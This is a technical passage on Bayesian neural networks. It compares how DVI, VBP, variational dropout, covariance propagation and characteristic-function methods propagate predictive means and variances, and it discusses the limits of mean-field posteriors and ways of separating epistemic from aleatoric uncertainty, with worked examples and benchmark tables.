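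## How accurate are the propagated means and variances?

DVI and VBP can give different means and variances for the same network with the same weights. The table below shows this for a single ReLU whose pre-activation is Gaussian with mean γ and variance 1. The exact columns use DVI's formulas, and the VBP columns use VBP's limiting rule, in which the gate is either fully open or fully closed.

| γ | Exact mean | Exact variance | VBP mean | VBP variance |
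|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.198 | 0.171 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.698 | 0.553 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.008 | 0.960 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3.000 | 0.998 | 3 | 1 |

VBP always underestimates the mean, by the same amount at γ and −γ. It overestimates the variance when the gate is open and underestimates it when the gate is closed. Softening the gate to C = 10 changes these entries by less than 0.01.

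The two rules agree closely when the mean is far from zero compared with the standard deviation. VBP's variance is only 0.25 per cent too high when the mean is three standard deviations above zero, but 81 per cent too high when it is half a standard deviation above. The error would be negligible for a unit with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, because its mean is five standard deviations above zero.

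Variational dropout's estimates are right on average but noisy. At γ = 0.5, the mean of ten draws has a standard error of √(0.553/10) = 0.24, which is larger than VBP's error of 0.20. With about 14 draws, the two errors would be about equal. However, the sampling error changes from one training step to the next and tends to average out, whereas VBP's error always has the same sign.

### Two units and an output

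Suppose the units with γ = 0.5 and γ = −0.5 are independent and feed an output through weights with mean 1 and variance 0.1. Each unit adds its mean to the output mean. It adds 1.1 times its variance plus 0.1 times its squared mean to the output variance. The exact results are

$$0.698+0.198=0.896,\qquad 1.1\,(0.553+0.171)+0.1\,(0.698^2+0.198^2)=0.849 .$$

VBP gives a mean of 0.5, which is 44 per cent too low, and a variance of 1.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5² = 1.125, which is 33 per cent too high.

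The two units' variance errors have opposite signs but do not cancel. For units with means γ and −γ and the same variance δ, VBP's output variances always sum to δ. The exact variances sum to δ minus twice the product of the two exact mean outputs, which here is 1 − 2 × 0.698 × 0.198 = 0.724. VBP will therefore tend to overestimate the variance a layer passes on if about half of its units are on, before covariances are taken into account.

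These errors also affect training. With a target of 0.9 and a noise precision of 4, the data-fit term for this output is −1.70 with the exact moments and −2.57 with VBP's. Part of the difference arises because VBP's mean is 0.4 away from the target, an error that is absent when the network's output is averaged exactly over its weights.

### The case for linearisation

Petersen and colleagues defend VBP's tangent rule as giving the closest Gaussian in total variation distance, and the unit with γ = 0.5 supports this. The rule misplaces only the probability below zero, so its distance from the true output is 0.31. A Gaussian with the correct mean and variance also misses the point mass at zero, and it fits the part above zero less well, so its distance is 0.34.

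The next layer can reverse this ranking, because it adds up many such outputs. If 100 independent copies of the unit each have an output weight of 0.1, their weighted sum is nearly Gaussian, with a mean of 6.98 and a standard deviation of 0.74. Linearisation gives a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, so its mean is 2.7 true standard deviations too low. Weights of mixed sign would cancel much of this error, but the best approximation for one unit may not be the best for a layer. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* likewise notes that the proof covers only a single neuron.

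Linearisation also works for the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean or variance to match. A weighted sum of independent Cauchy variables is also Cauchy, just as a weighted sum of independent Gaussians is Gaussian. Distributions with this property are called stable. A tangent only shifts and rescales its input, so the method of Petersen and colleagues can propagate either distribution through a network. They use it to predict confidence intervals and to withhold predictions on data unlike the training data.

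For smooth activation functions, moment matching should in theory be more accurate than linearisation. Curvature shifts the mean output by about half the second derivative times the input variance, and linearisation omits this shift. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* proves that, in a suitable measure of distance, reducing the input variance tenfold generally reduces the error of linearisation about tenfold and that of moment matching about a hundredfold. Linearisation can fail completely when the variance is large. For a sine function whose input has mean 0 and variance 9, it gives an output variance of 9, but the true value is 0.5.

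The paper also tested random networks with several hidden layers, measuring the KL divergence of each approximation from a Gaussian with the true output mean and covariance. With large input variances, linearisation's divergence was typically 340 times that of moment matching. Even with small variances, where linearisation should do best, moment matching had the lower divergence in all 32 cases with finite results.

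The theorem does not cover the ReLU, because the ReLU has a kink at zero. For a ReLU with γ = 0, linearisation's error in the mean is 0.40√δ, so reducing the variance tenfold only divides the error by about three. When γ is far from zero, the error vanishes much faster than one would expect from the theorem.

### Covariances between units

The two-unit example assumed independence, which fails from the second hidden layer on. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* gives an extreme case in which 100 hidden units are all copies of one variable with variance 1. Their average also has variance 1, but a method that drops covariances computes a variance of 0.01.

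Trained networks are less extreme, and the evidence from them is mixed. *Full-Covariance Smoothing of Bayesian Neural Networks for Online Adaptation* compares full and diagonal covariances in networks with two hidden layers, trained on one observation at a time. In CartPole, a simulation of balancing a pole on a cart, the full-covariance method had a one-step prediction error of 0.082, against 0.117 for KBNN, a diagonal method. But KBNN had the better log-likelihood, 5.71 against 4.79. On a simulated industrial control task, the full-covariance method did better on both measures. The two methods also update their weights differently, so these results do not isolate the effect of the covariances.

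Calculating the covariances accurately is no longer an obstacle. The series of Wright and colleagues, also called covariance propagation or CovProp, is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(h_i,h_k)=\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{\rho^n}{n!}\left(\delta_i^{n/2}\frac{\partial^n\mathbb E[h_i]}{\partial\gamma_i^n}\right)\left(\delta_k^{n/2}\frac{\partial^n\mathbb E[h_k]}{\partial\gamma_k^n}\right).$$

The series requires only the formula for a unit's mean output and its derivatives, so it also works for the GELU, a smooth function similar to the ReLU. For two ReLUs whose pre-activations have mean 1, variance 1 and correlation 0.5, the first three partial sums are 0.3539, 0.3612 and 0.3625. The third equals the exact covariance to four decimals. Across a wide range of means at this correlation, the largest error is 0.020 with one term and 0.0004 with four.

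Wright and colleagues also checked complete networks with fixed weights and noisy inputs against 75,000 samples per test. In random networks with four or eight layers, the sampled variance was on average 0.7 to 1.6 per cent larger than the computed one. In a convolutional network trained on MNIST, the difference was at most 0.9 per cent for each of the ten outputs. An earlier method, which replaces the network with a piecewise-linear approximation, was off by 38 to 73 per cent on the same outputs. Depth alone therefore does not make moment propagation inaccurate. But these tests are easier than tests on a Bayesian network, where random weights multiply random activations.

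*Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* replaces the series with closed formulas for the ReLU, GELU, sine and two other functions. The formulas also give the covariance between a layer's input and output, which VBP would need for residual connections. They do not extend to softmax, so they cannot be used for the attention layers of transformers.

### When the output is not Gaussian

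Exact means and covariances still leave out the shape of the distribution. In regression with constant noise, the shape of the final output's distribution does not matter for training, but the shape of an intermediate value's distribution affects the mean and variance after the next nonlinearity.

*Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* constructs a case where moment matching is very inaccurate. A hidden value is 0 or 2 with equal probability, so its mean and variance are both 1. The next unit switches on only when this value exceeds 3, which never happens. But a Gaussian with the same mean and variance exceeds 3 with probability 0.023. If the unit's output weight is 1,000, moment matching predicts a mean output of 23, but the true output is always zero.

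The shape of the output distribution also matters when the likelihood contains exponentials. In a Poisson model for counts, the network usually predicts the log of the expected count, so the data-fit term includes the average of e^η, where η is the output. If η is three times the ReLU of a Gaussian input with γ = 0.5 and variance 1, the average of e^η is about 404, but a Gaussian with the same mean and variance as η gives 98. The Gaussian underestimates the average because it gives too little probability to the largest values of η, which contribute most to it.

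For a sum over many units, the central limit theorem should reduce these problems. Wu and colleagues supported this with plots for layers of 128 units. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (November 2026) measures the effect by comparing DVI's predictions with samples from the same trained networks. The experiment used 20 networks at each of several widths from 8 to 256, all trained on the energy dataset. Each network had an ordinary hidden layer, then a Bayesian hidden layer of the same width, and a final layer with fixed weights.

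At 128 units, the total variation distance was 0.017 on average and 0.064 at the worst test input, so the probability of any event was off by at most 1.7 percentage points on average and 6.4 at worst. That is a good approximation for most inputs and most purposes. But total variation is insensitive to errors in the tails, where a probability of one in a million can be wrong by a factor of a thousand without noticeably changing the distance, and DVI's tails were too thin. DVI's output mean and variance are exact in this kind of network, so the errors come from the Gaussian assumption alone.

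The Gaussian approximation was least accurate where training data were scarce, which is where users most need to know the epistemic uncertainty. In a second experiment, a network with a 32-unit Bayesian layer was trained on 30 noisy points from a sine curve, with none between −1 and 1. DVI's predictive distribution agreed with 100,000 samples near the data, but its 99 per cent interval was too narrow in the gap. A likely reason is that the weights are less certain there, so more pre-activations straddle zero and a few rarely active units can dominate the output.

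### Characteristic functions

The paper's proposed method, CF-VI, avoids the Gaussian assumption by carrying the whole distribution through the layer. It represents a random variable X by its *characteristic function*, which gives the average of e^{itX} for each real number t, where i is the square root of −1. This function determines the distribution completely. Its main advantage here is that the characteristic function of a sum of independent variables is the product of their characteristic functions.

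For a ReLU with a Gaussian pre-activation, the characteristic function is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt\delta}\right)+e^{\,i\gamma t-\delta t^2/2}\;\Phi\!\left(\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt\delta}+i\sqrt{\delta}\,t\right).$$

The first term accounts for the probability mass at zero, and the second accounts for the part of the Gaussian above zero. CF-VI evaluates this expression at t times each unit's output weight and multiplies the results to get the output's characteristic function. An inverse Fourier transform then gives the output's full density.

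Training often does not require the density. Derivatives of the characteristic function at t = 0 give the moments, and its values at imaginary t give expectations such as E[e^η]. The data-fit term therefore has an exact formula for Gaussian, Poisson and Gamma likelihoods, but classification still requires a lower bound on it. The weights can have any distribution with a tractable characteristic function, not just a Gaussian one.

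The product rule requires independent units, which restricts CF-VI to one Bayesian hidden layer with fixed inputs and fixed output weights. Any earlier layers must be ordinary or use another method. With the one Bayesian layer, a training step takes about 1.8 times as long as in the same network without it.

The clearest gains came on French motor insurance claims data, with a Gamma likelihood and 16 Bayesian units. For drivers with a poor claims record, the paper computed the fitted model's probability of a claim above €80,000. DVI's estimate was too low by a factor of about 10⁸, and so was the average over 1,000 samples. Sampling approached the CF-VI estimate only with 10¹¹ samples.

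That comparison checks the calculations within a fitted model, not whether the model describes real claims. On held-out claims, CF-VI's log-likelihood was 0.069 per claim higher than DVI's. Among the largest 0.1 per cent of claims, the difference was 40.7 per claim. These claims account for more than half of CF-VI's overall lead, so the method matters mainly to someone concerned with rare, very large losses.

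Results on image classification were less consistent. The experiments used a frozen pretrained network and trained only a small final part with each method. On CIFAR-100, CF-VI had the lowest expected calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Its error was 3.1 per cent, against 4.8 for Bayes by Backprop, 5.6 for an ordinary final part and 7.9 for DVI, but its log-likelihood was slightly worse than the ordinary version's. On CIFAR-10, DVI was better calibrated than CF-VI, with an error of 1.5 per cent against 2.5. Exact propagation evidently does not guarantee good calibration, which also depends on the posterior family and, in classification, on the bound used for training.

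### A wrong formula can score well

The same paper reports results on eight of the usual UCI regression datasets. The networks had two hidden layers of 50 units so that covariances between units could matter, unlike in the 2019 experiments. The table gives test log-likelihoods, where higher is better.

| Dataset | CovProp | DVI | dDVI | CF-VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | −2.72 | −2.56 | −2.55 | −2.47 |
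| Concrete | −3.10 | −3.10 | −3.08 | −3.02 |
| Energy | −1.57 | −1.23 | −0.99 | −0.62 |
| Kin8nm | 1.246 | 1.282 | 1.286 | 1.284 |
| Naval | 3.94 | 6.72 | 6.85 | 6.15 |
| Power plant | −2.81 | −2.79 | −2.78 | −2.77 |
| Wine | −0.95 | −0.94 | −0.93 | −0.97 |
| Yacht | −0.62 | −0.52 | −0.34 | −0.25 |

dDVI, which drops the covariances altogether, beats DVI on every dataset, though often by very little. CovProp, which can calculate them to any accuracy, never beats DVI. Some of this may come from the training recipes, since the paper followed the original recipe for each method. Even so, more accurate covariances clearly did not produce higher scores.

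CF-VI's good results are not clear evidence for exact propagation either, because its first layer is not Bayesian. On the energy data, its prediction error was 0.47, close to the 0.48 of a method that makes only the final linear layer Bayesian. DVI, dDVI and CovProp, which have two Bayesian layers, had errors between 1.33 and 2.10. CF-VI's lead on that dataset probably comes more from having fewer random weights than from using characteristic functions. An ensemble of five separately trained ordinary networks ranked slightly ahead of both CF-VI and dDVI over the eight datasets.

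Training can hide errors in a propagation formula. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* illustrates this with a variable aZ, where Z is a standard Gaussian and a is learned. The variance of aZ is a², but a method that wrongly uses 2a would still get a perfect test score. If the data have variance 9, training would settle on a = 4.5, and the method would correctly predict a variance of 9. Sampling aZ with the learned a would instead give a variance of 20.25. Brendan Frey and Geoffrey Hinton had already observed in 1999 that learning can improve a bound on the log-likelihood even when the distribution over hidden values is wrong.

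VBP can benefit in the same way. In the two-unit example, its output mean was 0.396 too low. If the target is 0.896, training can add 0.396 to the output's bias, and VBP then predicts the target correctly. Sampling the trained network's weights would give an average output of 1.292, but someone who uses VBP for both training and prediction never computes that average.

A single set of weights can't fully compensate for the formula's error, because the error changes from input to input. Compensation also depends on training data, so nothing corrects the error in a gap in that data, like the one in the sine experiment. A random test split will usually miss this problem, since its inputs come from the same regions as the training inputs. The sine experiment doesn't show how large the problem is for DVI in practice, because the network was trained with CF-VI and its weights therefore weren't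 trained to compensate for DVI's error.

*Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* trained Bayesian networks with one hidden layer of GELUs on eleven regression datasets, using sampling with many draws. To test the propagation rules by themselves, it then held the learned weight distributions fixed and compared the rules with sampled predictions. On the two datasets the paper highlights, concrete and a set of measurements from Parkinson's patients, the series of Wright and colleagues came closer to the sampled mean and variance with each added term, and the exact formulas came closest.

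If the weights are independent, the hidden units in such a network have no covariances, so the extra terms can improve only the estimated variance of each unit. For the ReLU with γ = 0.5, the series gives a variance of 0.478 with one term and 0.550 with five; the exact value is 0.553. However, in the networks that Wright and colleagues trained from scratch, the choice of formula hardly changed the test scores.

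Haußmann and colleagues evaluate VBP in their main experiments by error rate and test log-likelihood. These scores cannot show how far VBP's variances are from those obtained by sampling the same weights.

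## What does the predictive uncertainty mean?

A Bayesian neural network's predictive variance can be wrong because the mean-field posterior has the wrong spread, because the method computes that spread inaccurately, or both. There are therefore three variances to distinguish. The *exact variance* is the predictive variance under the true posterior. The *mean-field variance* is the predictive variance under the fitted distribution q, computed exactly. The *reported variance* is the value that variational dropout, DVI or VBP outputs.

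### A model with two weights

Listing x twice in the data file turns the one-weight example into a two-weight model, f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ equals x₂ in every training example. The three measurements, the prior and the noise stay the same. The data constrain the sum of the weights but not their difference. The posterior precision matrix has 57 on the diagonal and 56 off it. The best mean-field approximation keeps only the diagonal, which gives each weight a variance of 1/57.

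| Input (x₁, x₂) | Prior variance | Exact variance | Mean-field variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), like the training data | 2 | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| (1, −1), unlike the training data | 2 | 2 | 0.035 |

Because the weights are uncorrelated under q, their sum and difference have the same variance, so q gives both inputs the same variance. That variance is too large by a factor of 2 where the data lie and too small by a factor of 57 where there are no data.

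Odgers and colleagues prove that, in Bayesian linear regression with the same prior variance for every weight, the mean-field variance is never smaller than the exact variance along the direction in which the training inputs vary most. They also show that the ratio of mean-field to exact variance always averages 1 over the principal directions of the posterior. Here the two ratios are 1.98 and 0.02.

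The excess can become extreme when many weights contribute to the same prediction. Suppose the file lists x 1,000 times, with each copy scaled down so that the total information stays the same. At a typical input with x = 1, the prior variance is 1 and the exact variance is 0.018, but the mean-field variance is 0.95. Each weight alone affects the prediction so little that the data barely constrain it. Odgers and colleagues construct a case in which the mean-field variance does not fall below the prior variance as the number of weights grows.

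They suggest correcting the excess with a *temperature* T, which in this model multiplies the mean-field variances. Setting T to about 0.5 gives the right answer at (1, 1), but (1, −1) would need T = 57. A "cold" posterior (T < 1) therefore suits inputs like the training data, while unfamiliar inputs call for a "warm" one (T > 1).

### One target, three reported numbers

This model has no ReLU, so DVI and VBP compute the mean-field variance exactly, and variational dropout samples from the correct distribution. All three would give a variance of 0.035 for the input (1, −1), apart from sampling noise. The exact variance is 2, but computing the mean-field variance more accurately would not recover it.

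The same holds in a network with ReLUs. If the methods share a prior, noise model and mean-field family, the ELBO is the same function of the weights' means and variances, and its maximum does not depend on how they evaluate it. Wu and colleagues describe DVI as an approximation to sampling with infinitely many draws. In their usual setup, however, DVI predicts a separate noise level for each input and learns its prior variances, so its target differs from that of VBP with constant noise and a fixed prior.

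The reported numbers differ partly because each method has a different source of error. Variational dropout estimates the variance from a finite number of draws. With ten draws of a Gaussian output, the standard error of that estimate is 47 per cent of the true variance. DVI and VBP have no sampling noise, but their propagation formulas introduce errors. Both kinds of error also affect training, so the methods usually learn different q's even when they share a target.

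### Noise that contains model variance

In regression with constant noise, the predictive variance at an input is s² + 1/β, where s² is the model variance and 1/β is the noise variance. The rule that Haußmann and colleagues use to update the noise level comes from maximising the data-fit term. For N training points, that term is

$$\frac N2\log\beta-\frac\beta2\sum_n\big[(y_n-m_n)^2+s_n^2\big]+\text{constant},$$

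and setting its derivative with respect to β to zero gives

$$\frac1\beta=\frac1N\sum_n(y_n-m_n)^2+\frac1N\sum_n s_n^2 .$$

On the training data, the average predictive variance includes the model variance twice, once in the noise estimate and once as a separate term added at prediction. If the mean squared residual is 0.8 and the mean model variance is 0.1, the noise estimate is 0.9 and the average predictive variance is 1.0.

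The total is too large for the training residuals, but it can be right for new data. Linear regression with 90 points, 10 weights, a flat prior and a true noise variance of 0.9 gives the same averages of 0.8 and 0.1 under the exact posterior. New measurements at the same inputs have an expected squared error of 1.0, which matches the total. One copy of the model variance makes up for the noise the weights were fitted to, and the other accounts for the error in those weights.

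This balance depends on the model variance being correct. In the two-weight example, the data determine only one combination of weights. The exact posterior gives the correction needed for one weight, while the mean-field posterior gives almost twice as much. The network for the Boston housing data has 700 weights and only about 455 training points, so a similar excess could matter there. Errors in the reported variance have the same effect. If a method gives a variance of 0.15 when the mean-field variance is 0.1, the noise estimate rises to 0.95 and the total to 1.1.

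The noise estimate also includes error from a poor fit. If a network predicts a constant for data that lie exactly on a sloped line, the residuals are large and training increases the noise estimate to account for them. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* calls the split between the two uncertainties a modelling convention for this reason.

### What samples show that a mean and variance do not

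If half of the plausible networks predict −1 at some input and the other half predict +1, the mean is 0 and the variance is 1. A Gaussian with these moments peaks at 0, which none of the networks predicts. A set of samples would show both groups. It would also show a skewed output, such as one that is usually near zero but occasionally very large.

In classification, we can compare the predictions of sampled networks to see whether the plausible networks disagree. Two inputs can both have an average predicted probability of 50 per cent for each of two classes. For one input, every sampled network predicts 50–50. For the other, half of the networks give the first class 99 per cent and half give it 1 per cent. The first case suggests an ambiguous image, and the second suggests that the training data did not determine how to classify the image.

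*Mutual information* measures this difference. It is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions:

$$I=H\big(\mathbb E_q[p]\big)-\mathbb E_q\big[H(p)\big],\qquad H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k .$$

When every network predicts 50–50, the entropy of the averaged prediction and the average entropy of the individual predictions are both 0.69, so the mutual information is zero. When the networks make confident but conflicting predictions, the average entropy is only 0.06 and the mutual information is 0.64.

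In *Uncertainty Quality*, a chapter of his doctoral thesis, Yarin Gal trained a small convolutional network on handwritten digits with dropout before its last layer, then ran it 100 times on each of twelve images of a 1 at increasing angles of rotation. The network classified the first five as 1, the next two as 5 and the rest as 7. For the two images classified as 5, the sampled probabilities of that class covered almost the whole range from 0 to 1. Gal argues that it would be sensible to ask a person to label these images.

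### Predictions for several inputs at once

A single draw of the weights gives a whole function, which matters whenever someone combines predictions. In the one-weight model, the prediction at x = 1 has a standard deviation of 0.13. If a user adds up the predictions for 100 items with x = 1, the sum has a standard deviation of 13, because when w is too high, it is too high for every item. Treating the 100 errors as independent would incorrectly give 1.3.

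DVI and VBP process each input separately and output no covariance between inputs, so they cannot produce the figure of 13. Variational dropout as normally run cannot produce it either, because local reparameterisation draws fresh noise for every input. This is harmless in training but removes the correlation between predictions at different inputs. Gal's chapter plots the equivalent contrast for dropout, where using one random mask for the whole test set produces coherent curves and drawing a new mask at each point produces only scatter around the mean.

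A simple remedy is to draw one set of weights and run every input through the resulting network. This works for all three methods because each learns a distribution over weights. For DVI and VBP, the spread of functions drawn this way may differ from the reported variance, as explained earlier. One could also extend DVI's covariance rules to pairs of inputs, but this would require more computation.

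### Class probabilities from a single pass

VBP can turn the means and variances of the logits into class probabilities in the same two ways as DVI, by using the second-order expansion or by sampling only the logits. With ten classes, each sample takes ten random numbers and no further passes through the network. Haußmann and colleagues report that sampling tends to perform as well as the expansion.

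The mutual information can also be computed from sampled logits. With two classes, only the difference between the logits matters. If this difference has mean 0 and variance 16, each class has an average probability of 50 per cent, the average entropy is 0.29, and the mutual information is 0.40.

This calculation needs the covariance of the logits. Two independent logits with variance 8 have a difference with variance 16. If the logits always change by the same amount, their difference has variance zero and the networks all give the same prediction. DVI can distinguish these cases because it tracks the covariance. VBP treats the logits as independent, so it would give a mutual information of 0.40 in both.

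Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, similarly propagates Gaussian means and variances through a network on small embedded processors. With an optimised compiler, this ran several orders of magnitude faster than a naive implementation of repeated sampling. On such devices, the speed may justify giving up whole sampled functions.

### Too little uncertainty between clusters

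If a dataset has two separate clusters, the uncertainty should rise in the gap between them. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, prove that a mean-field ReLU network with one hidden layer often cannot do this. Let p and q be two inputs on a line through the origin, on opposite sides of it, and let r lie between them and closer to the origin than either. Then

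$$\mathrm{Var}[f(r)]\le \mathrm{Var}[f(p)]+\mathrm{Var}[f(q)] .$$

If the standard deviation is 0.1 at both clusters, it can be at most 0.14 at r. A similar bound applies to lines that cross a coordinate plane at a right angle. These conditions are restrictive, but users commonly centre their data, which puts the origin in the middle of the data.

The limit arises because, with the first-layer weights fixed, each hidden unit adds to the output variance the variance of its output weight times the square of its ReLU output. As the input moves along a line, this contribution stays at zero and then curves upwards. The sum of these contributions is convex, so it cannot be low at both ends and high in the middle. Correlated output weights would add negative terms and make such a bump possible, but the mean-field approximation treats the weights as independent. Random first-layer weights add a part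 that need not be convex, which the proof bounds separately.

The limit applies to the family of distributions, so changing the prior or optimiser cannot remove it. DVI's variance is exact in such a network and satisfies the bound. VBP's approximate variance also satisfies it when the gates are sharp, because any unit that is on at r is also on at p or q, where it contributes at least as much.

Foong and colleagues then checked whether the true posterior has the same flaw. They used two references, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and a Gaussian process, which is the limit of an infinitely wide Bayesian network and has an exact solution. On data with two clusters, the references agreed closely and gave much higher uncertainty in the gap between the clusters, where the mean-field network's uncertainty was as low as at the data.

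The consequences were severe in an active-learning test on the naval dataset. Each model started with five labelled points. In each of 50 rounds, it received the label of the point with the highest predictive variance. The table shows the final test errors, scaled so that always predicting the average gives about 1.

| Method and choice of points | 1 hidden layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
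|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, most uncertain | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Gaussian process, random | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Mean-field, most uncertain | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Mean-field, random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

With one hidden layer, choosing points by the mean-field network's own uncertainty worked far worse than choosing them at random. This method kept selecting points at the edge of the data and missed whole clusters near the centre. Naval is also the dataset on which DVI had its largest lead over sampling in 2019, so a good test log-likelihood evidently does not guarantee that the uncertainty is useful for choosing data. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019), an earlier paper from the same group, also found that mean-field inference does well on the standard regression benchmarks but can fail catastrophically on test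 points from a gap in the training data.

### Returning to the prior

Mean-field networks can also learn too little. A unit whose weights keep their prior distribution adds nothing to the divergence term, so moving the weights away from the prior raises the ELBO only if the fit improves by more than the divergence grows. *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2022) proves an extreme version of this for constant Gaussian noise and odd activation functions such as tanh. As the network becomes wider, the predictions of the best mean-field posterior converge to those of the prior, so the training data lose their influence. The predictive mean returns to the prior along with the variance, whereas in the linear example with 1,000 copies only the variance did.

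Coker and colleagues show that the result need not hold for activation functions that are not odd, such as the ReLU. The result is therefore a reason for caution about wide mean-field networks, but it does not predict how the ReLU networks in DVI and VBP will behave.

The predictions a network returns to away from the training data depend on the prior variance, and a seemingly reasonable choice can imply implausible functions. Foong and colleagues point out that standard Gaussian priors on all parameters of a network with four hidden layers of 50 units give outputs with a standard deviation of about 1,000. Each ReLU layer multiplies the variance by roughly 25, half the number of units. Dividing the prior variance of each weight by the number of inputs to its layer prevents this growth. Haußmann and colleagues use a fixed precision without this scaling, so their prior over functions is broader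 in wider networks. Wu and colleagues' empirical Bayes procedure partly addresses the problem by adapting the variance of each layer to the data, but it cannot restore missing correlations.

### Does depth solve the problem?

*Liberty or Depth* (Farquhar, Smith and Gal, 2020) argues that deep networks do not need correlated weights, because their layers create correlations. In the function v(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), the effective weights on x₁ and x₂ are vw₁ and vw₂. Both contain v, so they vary together even if v, w₁ and w₂ are independent. The paper proves that three layers of independent weights can correlate every pair of effective weights in a linear network. It also proves that a sufficiently wide ReLU network with two hidden layers can match any predictive distribution at each input as closely as desired.

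Foong and colleagues have a similar theorem for the mean and variance, but their construction shows the theorem's limits. One unit in the last hidden layer computes the desired mean, and another computes the desired standard deviation and has an output weight with mean 0 and variance 1. The variance is then right at every input, but a single random number moves the whole function up or down. Even predictions at distant inputs therefore always move together, which a posterior over sensible functions would not imply.

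Training may not find good solutions even when they exist. Foong and colleagues trained mean-field networks of increasing depth on the two-cluster data. The standard deviation in the gap between the clusters was often ten times too small, and adding layers did not help. When they started training from weights that already gave the right uncertainty in the gap, maximising the ELBO removed it. This suggests that better optimisation is not enough. Farquhar and colleagues attribute several successes of mean-field networks to fixes for problems such as noisy gradients, which DVI and VBP also address. But a noise-free gradient still leads to the overconfident solution if that solution has a higher ELBO.

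Most of the opposing evidence comes from different tests. Farquhar and colleagues compared diagonal and richer covariances in deep image classifiers and found no significant difference in performance. Farquhar's thesis, *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022), however, includes a gap experiment. A network with three hidden layers of 100 units showed clearly more uncertainty between clusters than one with a single layer, though still less than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Unlike Foong and colleagues, Farquhar also tuned the balance between prior and data. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) questions whether mean-field posteriors are as restrictive as people believe, since Hamiltonian Monte Carlo beat them only on accuracy in the paper's single-layer tests. It also doubts that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo should be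 considered a gold standard.

Depth makes accurate uncertainty possible, but the low-dimensional tests give little reason to expect it from ordinary training. A more direct approach is to restore correlations between weights. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) writes each weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices, whose entries have independent Gaussian distributions. Weights that share factor entries therefore vary together. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units, factors of width 10 need 40,000 means and variances, compared with two million for the mean-field posterior. Placing the prior on the factors avoids the undefined divergence that affects dropout with shared noise.

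### Can anyone tell the two uncertainties apart?

In regression, one usually runs several sampled networks, each of which predicts a mean and a noise variance. The variance of the means is the epistemic uncertainty, and the average of the noise variances is the aleatoric uncertainty. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) does this with Monte Carlo dropout on pulse signals from optical sensors, and notes that the two estimates tend to be significantly correlated. Some correlation is natural, because noisy cases are often also rare in the training data.

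DVI also links the aleatoric and epistemic estimates, because its noise estimate rises with Σ_ℓℓ, the uncertainty about the log noise level. Far from the data, Σ_ℓℓ may grow from 0.2 to 2. If ⟨ℓ⟩ stays at log 0.25, the estimate of the supposedly irreducible noise then rises from 0.28 to 0.68, though only the epistemic uncertainty has changed. With constant noise, as in VBP, the aleatoric estimate is the same for every input, so it is uncorrelated with the epistemic estimate even on data where the noise varies.

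Several groups have tried to design models that separate the two estimates. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) attributes the correlation between them to deriving both from one predictive distribution. It trains one set of parameters on prediction errors and another on persistent ambiguity in the labels. This substantially reduced the correlation on five benchmarks. On three regression datasets, *HybridFlow* (2025) also reports weaker correlations for its model than for networks trained with a Gaussian likelihood.

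Low correlation is weak evidence of success, however, because two independent sets of random numbers would also be uncorrelated. Good performance on a practical task doesn't prove success either. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) cites ValUES, an extensive earlier comparison in which the measure that theory recommends for a task often did not work best.

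A stricter test needs data for which the right answer is known. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) took the inputs of 13 real datasets and generated artificial targets from known distributions over functions, so they could compute the exact posterior and compare 17 methods with it. They define epistemic uncertainty as the expected excess error of the prediction a user receives. For squared error, this is the variance of the exact posterior plus the squared distance between the prediction and the exact posterior mean. For example, if the exact posterior has mean 2.0 and variance 0.1 and the network predicts 2.5, the epistemic uncertainty is 0.1 + 0.5² = 0.35.

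Most of the methods followed the posterior variance more closely than this total, so they left out the error in their own predictions. The two closest to the truth were both based on Gaussian processes. The spread of q cannot include this kind of error, because it measures only how far the sampled networks lie from their own average. A network that underfits can therefore have a small model variance and a large error, and training with constant noise puts much of that error into the estimate of 1/β.

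## How are accuracy and log-likelihood measured?

Accuracy scores compare a network's best single prediction with the right answer and don't measure the spread around that prediction. In classification, the usual score is the *error rate*, the share of test examples the network puts in the wrong class. In regression, it is the *root mean squared error* (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between prediction and target. For example, errors of 1 and 7 give an RMSE of 5, the square root of the average of 1 and 49.

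The *test log-likelihood* scores the whole predictive distribution. It is the average, over N test points, of the log of the probability or density that the model gave to the answer that occurred:

$$\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(y_n\mid x_n,D).$$

A classifier that gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 has a log-likelihood of −0.11 on that example, and one that gives it 0.01 has a log-likelihood of −4.61. Giving ten classes equal probability always scores −2.30. Many papers report the negative of the average over examples, the NLL, for which lower is better.

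### Overconfidence and underconfidence

If the predictive distribution is a Gaussian with mean m and variance v, the score for a target y is

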